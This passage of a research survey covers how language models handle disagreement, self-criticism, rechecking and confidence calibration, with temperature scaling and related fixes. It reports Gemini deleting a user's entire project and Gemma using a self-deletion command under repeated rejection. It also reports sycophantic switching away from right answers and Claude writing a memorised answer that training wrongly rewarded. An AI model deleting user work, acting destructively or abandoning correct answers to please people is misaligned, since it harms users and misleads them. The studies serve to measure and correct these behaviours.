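Some loss of confidence is reasonable when someone disagrees. Suppose a model is 80% confident in one of two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = 0.63$$

so it should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

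Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma 3 12B with this standard in their experiment on city latitudes, in which a fictitious adviser had a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. When the prompt hid Gemma's first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice raised it only 1.1 times as much. In the example above, a fall 2.58 times as large would take the model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.37, and it would switch answers. The table compares the confidence below which a model should follow opposing advice with the confidence below which Gemma followed it more than half the time.

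| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below | Gemma mostly switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy on two-option questions is no better than guessing, yet Gemma usually followed its advice unless Gemma's own confidence was above 0.77. Some of this switching was due to chance, since Gemma also changed some hidden answers when it received no advice.

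Gemma was less likely to change its first answer when that answer was displayed. After opposing advice, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of displayed ones, and a displayed answer made it overconfident even without advice. This effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the displayed answer to another model. Gemma therefore gave too much weight both to its own visible answer and to disagreement.

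The adviser contradicted Gemma's first answer whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had set the difficulty so that about 75% of first answers would be right. If Gemma then switched 85% of the time, it must have given up a right answer on at least 60% of the questions. Some of this switching was reasonable, because the prompt sometimes described the adviser as 100% accurate, and Gemma had no way to know that this was false.

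The cause is unknown. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings of answers may teach models to defer to others, a tendency called sycophancy, but they did not compare models with and without such training. Simple sycophancy fits the results poorly, since it should make a model overreact to agreement as well as to disagreement.

A model's stated confidence is an unreliable guide to whether it was right to back down. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. In a separate step, the models chose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, confidence on a verbal scale predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the choice than for correctness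 across eight combinations of model and test. For calibrated token probabilities, the difference was close to zero or negative in seven of the eight. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern in their stated confidence.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examines whether a model's stated confidence simply reflects token probabilities or comes from a separate evaluation of the answer. Kumaran's results favour a separate signal. The part of stated confidence not shared with token probabilities still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was correct. None of the questions involved criticism. If the result carries over to cases that do, a model whose confidence drops from 90% to 40% after a complaint has mainly become less likely to stand by its answer, and may not have found an error in it.

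### Self-criticism in Gemma and Gemini

In August 2025, Business Insider and Futurism reported on conversations in which Google's Gemini called itself a failure. In some cases it had deleted a user's entire project. Google said it was working on a fix.

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) turned such anecdotes into a test in which the user rejected every reply a model gave to a task, typically with "No, that's not right. Try again." The tasks included number puzzles with no solution, factual questions, matters of opinion and requests from real users. Conversations lasted three to eight turns, and in some the user was aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. Claude Sonnet 4 rated each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. A mild apology scored 1 or 2, "Why is my brain struggling?" scored 5 or 6, and an incoherent breakdown scored 9 or 10. A second model also rated 260 of the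 replies, and 78% of its scores were within one point of Claude's.

Over 70% of eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B reached a score of 5 or more. The share was below 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so a single-question test would have missed most of the problem.

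The puzzles in the eight-turn conversations had no solution, so the user was right to reject the answers, and Gemma had no right answer to give up. The scores therefore measure self-critical language, not self-doubt in the behavioural sense. They also cannot show whether a model feels anything. Soligo and colleagues leave open whether the language reflects internal states, role-play or patterns learned from text.

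### What post-training contributed

Soligo and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo to test whether post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, was responsible. Base models do not reliably hold conversations, so the researchers had each model continue the opening of a reply. They created these openings by cutting off 20 highly frustrated Gemma replies early and having another model paraphrase what remained.

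Post-trained Gemma wrote highly frustrated continuations of neutral openings 6% of the time, compared with 2% for its base model and 0% for post-trained Qwen and OLMo. The three base models behaved similarly, so post-training seems to have made frustration more likely in Gemma and less likely in the other two. The comparison used only 20 openings, all from Gemma.

Nobody outside Google can yet say which part of Gemma's post-training caused this. Soligo and colleagues had no access to the training data or intermediate checkpoints. Repeated failures, harsh penalties or self-critical example replies could each be responsible, and no published experiment has separated their effects. The results do not support Farzulla's comparison with trauma, because they do not show that Gemma received unusually severe penalties.

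### Training a calmer response

To produce calm examples, Soligo and colleagues added reassuring sentences to the prompts. This alone was not a sufficient remedy, since 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. They kept only the calmest replies, removed the reassurance from the prompts, and paired 280 frustrated replies with calm ones to the same puzzles. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

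$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_f)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_f)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the calm reply, $y_f$ the frustrated one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before training, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the calm reply gains probability relative to the frustrated one.

One epoch of training cut the share of replies scoring 5 or more from 35% to 0.3%, averaged over all conversation types. The improvement extended to factual questions and requests from real users, although the training pairs contained only number puzzles. Scores on tests of mathematics, science and emotional understanding did not fall. Ordinary fine-tuning on 650 calm replies, with no frustrated ones for contrast, did not help.

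The trained model was much better at avoiding a spiral than at getting out of one. When it had to continue a reply that already expressed extreme frustration, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) later tested longer conversations in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, rejecting 20 replies in a row from Gemma 3 27B. The tasks were either real user requests or trick puzzles, such as finding the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more. In some runs, the prompt gave Gemma a command for deleting itself. Gemma used it in 47% of puzzle conversations, but never in a control where the user did not reject its answers.

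The researchers' remedy was consistency training. They collected 1,868 conversations that had led to frustrated replies and trained Gemma to respond to each with a calm reply it had written to the original question alone, sometimes with the tone adjusted. Gemma thus learned to respond after many rejections much as it would have at the start. The researchers also tried three methods that match the model's internal activity instead of its output, and used ordinary training on general instructions as a control.

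| Training | Score of 5 or more at turn 20, puzzles | Score of 5 or more at turn 20, user requests | Deletion command, puzzles | Deletion command, user requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 62.4% | 47% | 42% |
| General instructions | 46.7% | 78.4% | 9% | 18% |
| Matching calm replies | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 2% |
| Matching internal activity | 86.7–94.7% | 84.8–89.6% | 36–43% | 32–45% |

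Gautam and colleagues think matching internal activity failed because most of a long, rejected conversation has no counterpart in the original question, which leaves the target poorly defined, while a calm reply is a clear target.

The successful version had good and bad side effects. It refused 87% of harmful requests in one test, up from 49%, although training on general instructions alone raised refusals to 65%. In a test of misleading arguments, its biased answers rose by 14.4 percentage points. Staying calm when a user merely says "wrong" is therefore a different skill from resisting a bad argument. The frustration scores also do not measure whether the model keeps right answers and corrects wrong ones. In one example, the trained model still gave the correct price of five cents after 13 rejections, but it would have received the same score for repeating a wrong answer just as calmly.

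In a post on the forum LessWrong, Shah describes attempts to solve the problem by changing only the conversation. Encouraging rejections ("You're getting closer!") cut the use of the deletion command on puzzles by about three quarters, but the conversations that reached turn 20 ended with higher frustration than under neutral rejections. Rewriting all of Gemma's earlier replies in a calm tone helped only briefly, and frustration returned to a score of 5 or more within five to seven turns once the rejections resumed. Gemma was therefore not just copying its earlier tone, which supports the view that the tendency lies in its weights. All these experiments used one model and very blunt feedback, so the results may not apply when a user explains what is wrong.

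### Rechecking answers that are already right

Reasoning models write long working before they answer, and much of it goes over results they have already reached. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located every point in the working of eight models where a possible final answer appeared, then checked whether the text that followed changed it. On five mathematics tests, over 90% of these later passages left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

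The 90% figure doesn't measure self-doubt, because some of the passages that changed nothing repeated a wrong answer. Peng and colleagues counted only repeated checks of correct work. They used another language model to identify these checks, and it flagged them in 62% of one 32-billion-parameter model's solutions to competition-style problems, but in only 5.9% of its solutions to grade-school problems.

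In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied checks on both intermediate steps and final answers. They distinguished rechecking, which verifies an earlier result, from rethinking, which changes the approach. In Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up 40% to 58% of all reflective steps, and 85% to 95% of those rechecks found no error. Easier tests tended to prompt more rechecking, although it would be more sensible to spend that effort on harder ones.

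A check that finds nothing can still be worth making. Suppressing checks shows what they contribute. Kang and colleagues stopped a model's reasoning at its first answer, or at its third if a small classifier had marked the problem as likely to benefit from continuing. Long and colleagues interrupted only rechecks and left the rest of the reasoning intact. The selective version of their method looks up 30 similar rechecks from past solutions and, if more than 80% of them were unnecessary, inserts a sentence telling the model to proceed.

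| Model | Intervention | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Stop at first answer (Kang) | −29.9% | −3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Stop at first or third answer (Kang) | −24.5% | −2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Suppress all rechecks (Long) | −11.4% | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Suppress selected rechecks (Long) | −8.6% | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Suppress all rechecks (Long) | −11.0% | −2.5 |
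| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Suppress selected rechecks (Long) | −7.8% | −0.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Suppress all rechecks (Long) | −12.7% | −1.7 |
| QwQ-32B | Suppress selected rechecks (Long) | −8.9% | +0.6 |

Removing all the checks lowers accuracy in every case, so at least some of them are useful. On the difficult AIME 2025 problems, stopping at the first answer lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. Selective suppression saves fewer tokens but loses little or no accuracy. Its gains of about half a point are too small to show that it improves a model. Inserting only "No need to check" sometimes led to more checking, while inserting a sentence that also pointed to the next step usually worked.

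A prompt can achieve a similar saving. Peng and colleagues told four models to check first whether a question contained all the necessary information and, if so, to answer in as few tokens as possible. Solutions to three sets of math problems became 37% shorter on average, and accuracy rose by about 3 points, mostly because of large gains on one unusually easy set. Rechecking of correct work fell from 62% to 38% on the competition-style problems but rose from 5.9% to 17.2% on the grade-school ones. Because the prompt combined the check with an instruction to be brief, the experiment cannot show how much the check contributed. Peng and colleagues attribute the rechecking to excessive deference to the user, but they did not test this explanation.

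### Training data that teaches rechecking

Kang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training data shape any of these behaviours. They took solutions in which Qwen3-8B had reached the right answer more than six times, and cut them off after the answer's first, second or later appearance, up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned two models on each version, using the same total number of training tokens. Models trained on solutions with six appearances wrote about 5,600 more tokens after their first answer than models trained on solutions with one, so more rechecking in the examples led to more rechecking by the models.

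The longer examples also raised accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain (3.75 points) came from better first answers. Kang and colleagues suspect that the extra working exposes a model to several ways of solving each problem. If so, a developer who removes all rechecking from the training data would get shorter answers but lose this benefit. Adding more examples of successful corrections did not make the models any better at correcting themselves.

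### A wrong answer that training rewarded

Faulty rewards can produce something close to self-doubt. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic describes "answer thrashing", in which the model swings between two answers during training. In one case, Claude repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24, wrote 48, objected to its own mistake and wrote 48 again. Its final answer was 48. The correct area was 24, but training had rewarded 48 because the answer key was wrong.

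Anthropic traced Claude's internal activity and found that a feature promoting the answer "48" was already active while Claude was reading the problem. This suggests that Claude had memorised the rewarded answer, which then competed with its correct calculation. The error is the same as a verifier's false positive, but here the conflict is visible in Claude's working.

Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with wrong labels, and did not see it in ordinary pilot use. This is the most direct evidence so far linking faulty training data to a model abandoning an answer it can get right, but it comes only from an observed pattern and the analysis of one transcript. Researchers could test the link by planting wrong labels in some problems and leaving matched problems unchanged, to measure how often wrong labels cause thrashing, and then correcting the labels to see whether it stops.

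## Measuring confidence errors and correcting them after training

Claude's written reasoning showed the correct area next to the wrong answer, but most models leave no such record. An engineer who sees only worse outputs has to find out whether the model has lost an ability or still has it but misjudges or withholds its answers. Rescaling a model's confidence takes minutes and doesn't change its weights, while restoring a lost ability requires more training or an older checkpoint.

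### Lost ability or distorted confidence

Each row of the table pairs a symptom with a measurement that separates the two cases.

| Symptom | Measurement | Mistaken reading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines most questions | Accuracy when it has to answer | It has forgotten the answers |
| It is very confident and often wrong | Accuracy and AUROC, compared with an earlier checkpoint | It knows less than before |
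| Its reward keeps rising | An audit of accepted answers | It is getting better at the task |
| It gives nearly the same reply to everything | How much the replies depend on the input, as well as entropy | It is confident because the inputs are easy |
| It learns little from new data | A newly initialised network trained on the same data, and a count of dormant units | The new data are bad |
| It fails some attempts at a task | Success in at least one of several attempts, and in all of them | It cannot do the task |

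Evidence for the last row comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four similar prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt and got at least one prompt right in every family, but they got all four right in only 85.8% of families on average. A model that failed at random on 3% of attempts would get all four right in about 89% of families ($0.97^4$). So most of these failures look like occasional slips, and a single failed attempt is weak evidence of a missing skill.

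### Where the expected calibration error misleads

Suppose a model gives ten answers with 95% confidence, seven of them right, and ten with 85% confidence, all of them right. Grouping all answers above 80% confidence together gives an average confidence of 90%, an accuracy of 85% and an ECE of 0.05. Splitting them into two groups at 90% gives gaps between confidence and accuracy of 0.25 and 0.15, and an ECE of 0.20. The ECE is lower with one group because the overconfident and underconfident answers partly cancel out.

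Very narrow groups exaggerate the calibration error instead. If a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer 70% confidence and each answer is in its own group, the gap is 0.3 for a right answer and 0.7 for a wrong one. The ECE then averages $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$, although the true calibration error is zero.

The grouping also matters in practice, especially for confidence stated in words. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's ECE on a multiple-choice knowledge test differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, depending on whether it was calculated with 10 or 20 groups. Most of the model's stated confidences were numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a boundary moved many answers into a different group. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) chooses the number of groups with ECESweep,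 which takes the largest number for which accuracy still rises from each group to the next.

Comparisons between models depend less on the grouping rule than single ECE values do. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed the ECE of a model called Laya under five grouping rules. The result ranged from 0.133 to 0.156, but under every rule two recalibrated versions had a lower ECE than the original and ranked in the same order.

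A model can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for the people whose predictions matter most. The clinical models in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) had much larger calibration errors for patients with a condition than for those without it, however many confidence groups were used to calculate the error. For uses where one badly calibrated confidence group is dangerous, Valdenegro-Toro mentions the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group. This measure is sensitive to chance when a group is small.

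The ECE can also fall just because accuracy rises. A model that gives every answer 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.35 when 60% of its answers are right and 0.20 when 75% are. Its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers in either case, so AUROC stays at 0.5. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a uniformly confident model can look well calibrated on an easy test. Something similar happened in Ma and colleagues' GRPO run, where the ECE fell although confidence rose.

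*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends splitting a proper score into two parts instead. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $a_p$ is the accuracy of answers with confidence $p$, the Brier score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-c)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p-a_p)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[a_p(1-a_p)\big]$$

The first part is the calibration error. The second is small when confidence sorts answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. For the model that always states 95% confidence, the first part is 0.12 and the second is 0.24 at 60% accuracy, and they are 0.04 and 0.19 at 75%. The formula for the first part needs no grouping, as stated in the guide, but estimating $a_p$ from a finite test set still takes some grouping or smoothing unless many answers share exactly the same confidence.

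Even a proper score should be reported with accuracy. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, 0.42, but nearly its best Brier score outside English, 0.20. A model that always stated 42% confidence and was always wrong would have similar scores, with an ECE of 0.42 and a Brier score of 0.18. A model that stated 50% confidence and was right half the time would have a worse Brier score, 0.25. The paper concludes that calibration figures should not be interpreted where accuracy is at or below chance.

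### Token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement

Token probabilities require no extra computation, but many commercial services do not show them. They also measure confidence in a particular wording, so a long answer can have a low probability even when each token is likely. An answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, has a total probability of 0.36. The geometric mean per token is 0.98, but that is not the probability that the answer is correct. In a reasoning model, the final answer often has a probability near 1 because the model has already reached it in the preceding reasoning.

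Stated confidence is available for almost any task, and it is what users see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than raw probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. But it varies with how the model is asked for it, and models state more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks a model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness is another reason for caution.

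The third source is agreement among repeated answers. If the homework assistant answers 17 × 6 ten times and gives 102 in seven of them, its confidence in 102 is 70%. Unlike the probability of a single response, this measure combines the different wordings and lines of reasoning that lead to the same answer. Sampling ten answers takes ten times as much computation as sampling one, and the standard error is still about 14 percentage points. Free text also requires a way to decide when two answers mean the same thing. If a model makes the same mistake every time, this method gives 100% confidence in the wrong answer.

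These figures can differ widely for the same question. An assistant might state 95% confidence, give the final token a probability of 0.99, and give the same answer in only 60% of repeated attempts. An evaluation should therefore use the measure that somebody will act on. An automatic system that withholds doubtful answers can use token probabilities or agreement between attempts, while a test of what a patient will believe has to use the wording the patient reads.

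Developers publish few calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. The GPT-4 report had included some.

### How often current models guess

Outside tests partly fill the gap. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a factual knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Artificial Analysis says the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. Models answer each question once, without tools, and another model grades the answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The scores are not comparable with those from the original version, which had 6,000 questions.

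The firm's "hallucination rate" leaves out the correct answers, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Artificial Analysis estimates how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October 2026 rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and, at high effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a November rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra.

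A rate of 50% does not mean half of a model's answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which lets readers estimate how each model handled the full set of questions.

| Model and effort | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
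| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gave fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 but has a higher rate, because it left few questions unanswered. The better behaviour depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Carbon beats Opus by 54 to 48. If the penalty is less than about 0.6, Opus scores higher.

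The rate does not show why a model guesses. The model may be overconfident, or it may have low confidence and answer anyway, because training and most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. The test does not measure confidence, so it cannot distinguish these explanations. The rate can also change with the effort setting. Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high. A low rate does not show that a model is knowledgeable, since LFM3-1.7B, a small model, had the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. It also does not show that a model declined the right questions. Checking this for Carbon would require a test that forces it to answer the questions it left unanswered.

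### Temperature scaling

If a model's answers are good but its confidence is too high, the simplest correction is to divide all the logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before softmax:

$$p_j(T) = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples the model has not trained on. Suppose every example has two options, with logits of 4 and 0, and the first option is right in a share $a$ of them. If $p$ is the scaled probability of the first option, the average slope of the loss with respect to $1/T$ is

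$$a \times 4(p - 1) + (1-a) \times 4p = 4(p - a)$$

The slope is zero at $p = a$, so the best temperature makes confidence equal to accuracy. At $T = 1$, a logit gap of 4 gives a confidence of 98%. If only 88% of the answers are right, the gap has to shrink to $\log(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$, so the best temperature is $T = 2$. In real data the gaps vary, and one temperature can match confidence to accuracy only on a kind of average.

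The ratio between two options' probabilities is $e^{(z_a - z_b)/T}$. At any temperature $T$, this is above 1 whenever $z_a$ is larger than $z_b$, so changing the temperature doesn't affect the ranking of options or the accuracy. The ranking of different questions by confidence also stays the same when there are two options, but it can change a little when there are more.

For the same reason, temperature scaling cannot restore a collapsed model. Suppose the wildlife camera's classifier gives every photograph a logit of 6 for "deer" and 0 for "fox". It is 99.8% confident in each label but only 80% accurate, because eight photographs in ten show deer. A temperature of 4.3 lowers its confidence to 80% and its ECE to zero, but the classifier still labels every fox as a deer because its logits contain no information about which photographs show foxes.

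Temperature scaling became popular after Chuan Guo and colleagues studied image classifiers in 2017. They found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident, and that a single temperature removed most of the calibration error. They also saw the loss on new images rise while accuracy was still improving. The networks were overfitting in their probabilities but not yet in their answers, much like Ruan and colleagues' language model eight years later.

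A more flexible correction can reduce calibration error less than a simpler one. Isotonic regression maps old confidence to new with a step function whose only restriction is that it never decreases. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, temperature scaling cut Laya's ECE, measured with ten equal-width bins, from 0.143 to 0.073, while isotonic regression cut it only to 0.108. The test had 1,065 items, and each group of questions got its own correction, so the step functions probably had too few examples to fit well. Language models wrote the labels, but the result hardly changed on the 1,028 items where an independent model agreed with the labels.

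### Label smoothing and ensembles

Label smoothing acts earlier, during training, but belongs here because developers often choose between it and temperature scaling. It replaces the target of 1 for the correct option with something slightly lower. With a smoothing strength $\varepsilon$ and $K$ options, the targets are

$$y_{\text{right}} = 1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}, \qquad y_{\text{other}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

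With label smoothing of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two options, the target probability for the correct option is 0.95. The gradient $p - 0.95$ is zero at a logit gap of 2.9, so repeated passes over the data don't keep enlarging the logits.

Label smoothing builds a small error into the model's confidence. If A is right 70% of the time, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.68. On easy questions the model cannot learn to be more than 95% sure, even if it is right 99.9% of the time. Rafael Müller and colleagues found in 2019 that label smoothing improved calibration about as well as temperature scaling, but also erased information about which wrong options resemble the right one. In 2024 Guoxuan Xia and colleagues reported a more serious drawback. Smoothing made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it lowers the top logit more when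 the model is likely to be right. A developer who wants to withhold doubtful answers should therefore be wary of label smoothing, and of treating a low ECE as evidence for it.

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately. Suppose three networks give a photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 of being a cat. The average is 0.78, still wrong but much less certain. For $M$ networks with predictions $p_m$ and average $\bar{p}$, the squared error of the average is

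$$(\bar{p} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar{p})^2$$

In the example this is $0.68 - 0.07 = 0.61$. The ensemble's Brier score is never worse than the average of its members' scores, and the improvement equals the disagreement among the members' predictions.

Averaging the networks' predictions doesn't help when they all make the same mistake, and networks that trained on the same duplicated document, or against the same faulty verifier, are likely to share its errors. Averaging well-calibrated networks that disagree also produces an underconfident ensemble, which then needs a temperature below 1. Training and running five networks takes five times as much compute as one, which few developers will accept for a large language model. Sampling one model five times takes less compute but leaves out the disagreement that comes from different training runs.

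### When the data change

A temperature is right only for data like those used to fit it. The model whose confidence fell from 98% to 88% had a temperature of 2. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the model's accuracy falls to 70% while its logits stay the same, the temperature has to rise to 4.7. Until someone refits it, the model is 18 points overconfident. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested this in 2019 by corrupting images increasingly severely. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but fell behind other methods as the corruption increased. Ensembles did best, though they also became less reliable.

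Refitting the temperature takes fewer labels than retraining because it estimates only one number. With 200 labelled scans from the new scanner and accuracy near 70%, the standard error of the accuracy is about 3 points, small enough to detect an 18-point gap. The labelled scans have to be a representative sample. If doctors label only the cases that worried them, the sample's accuracy will probably be too low and the new temperature too high.

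If only the class frequencies have changed, the prior-shift correction works better than temperature scaling because it can change which class the model ranks first. Without any labels, an engineer has to assume something about the new data. Sumit and colleagues matched a model's average entropy to that of its calibrated original, which worked because the questions stayed the same while the weights changed. On harder questions, this method would keep the model's average entropy the same when it should rise.

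Adaptive models need this check repeatedly, because every update can shift the scale of the logits, as repeated self-training did in Sumit and colleagues' experiment.
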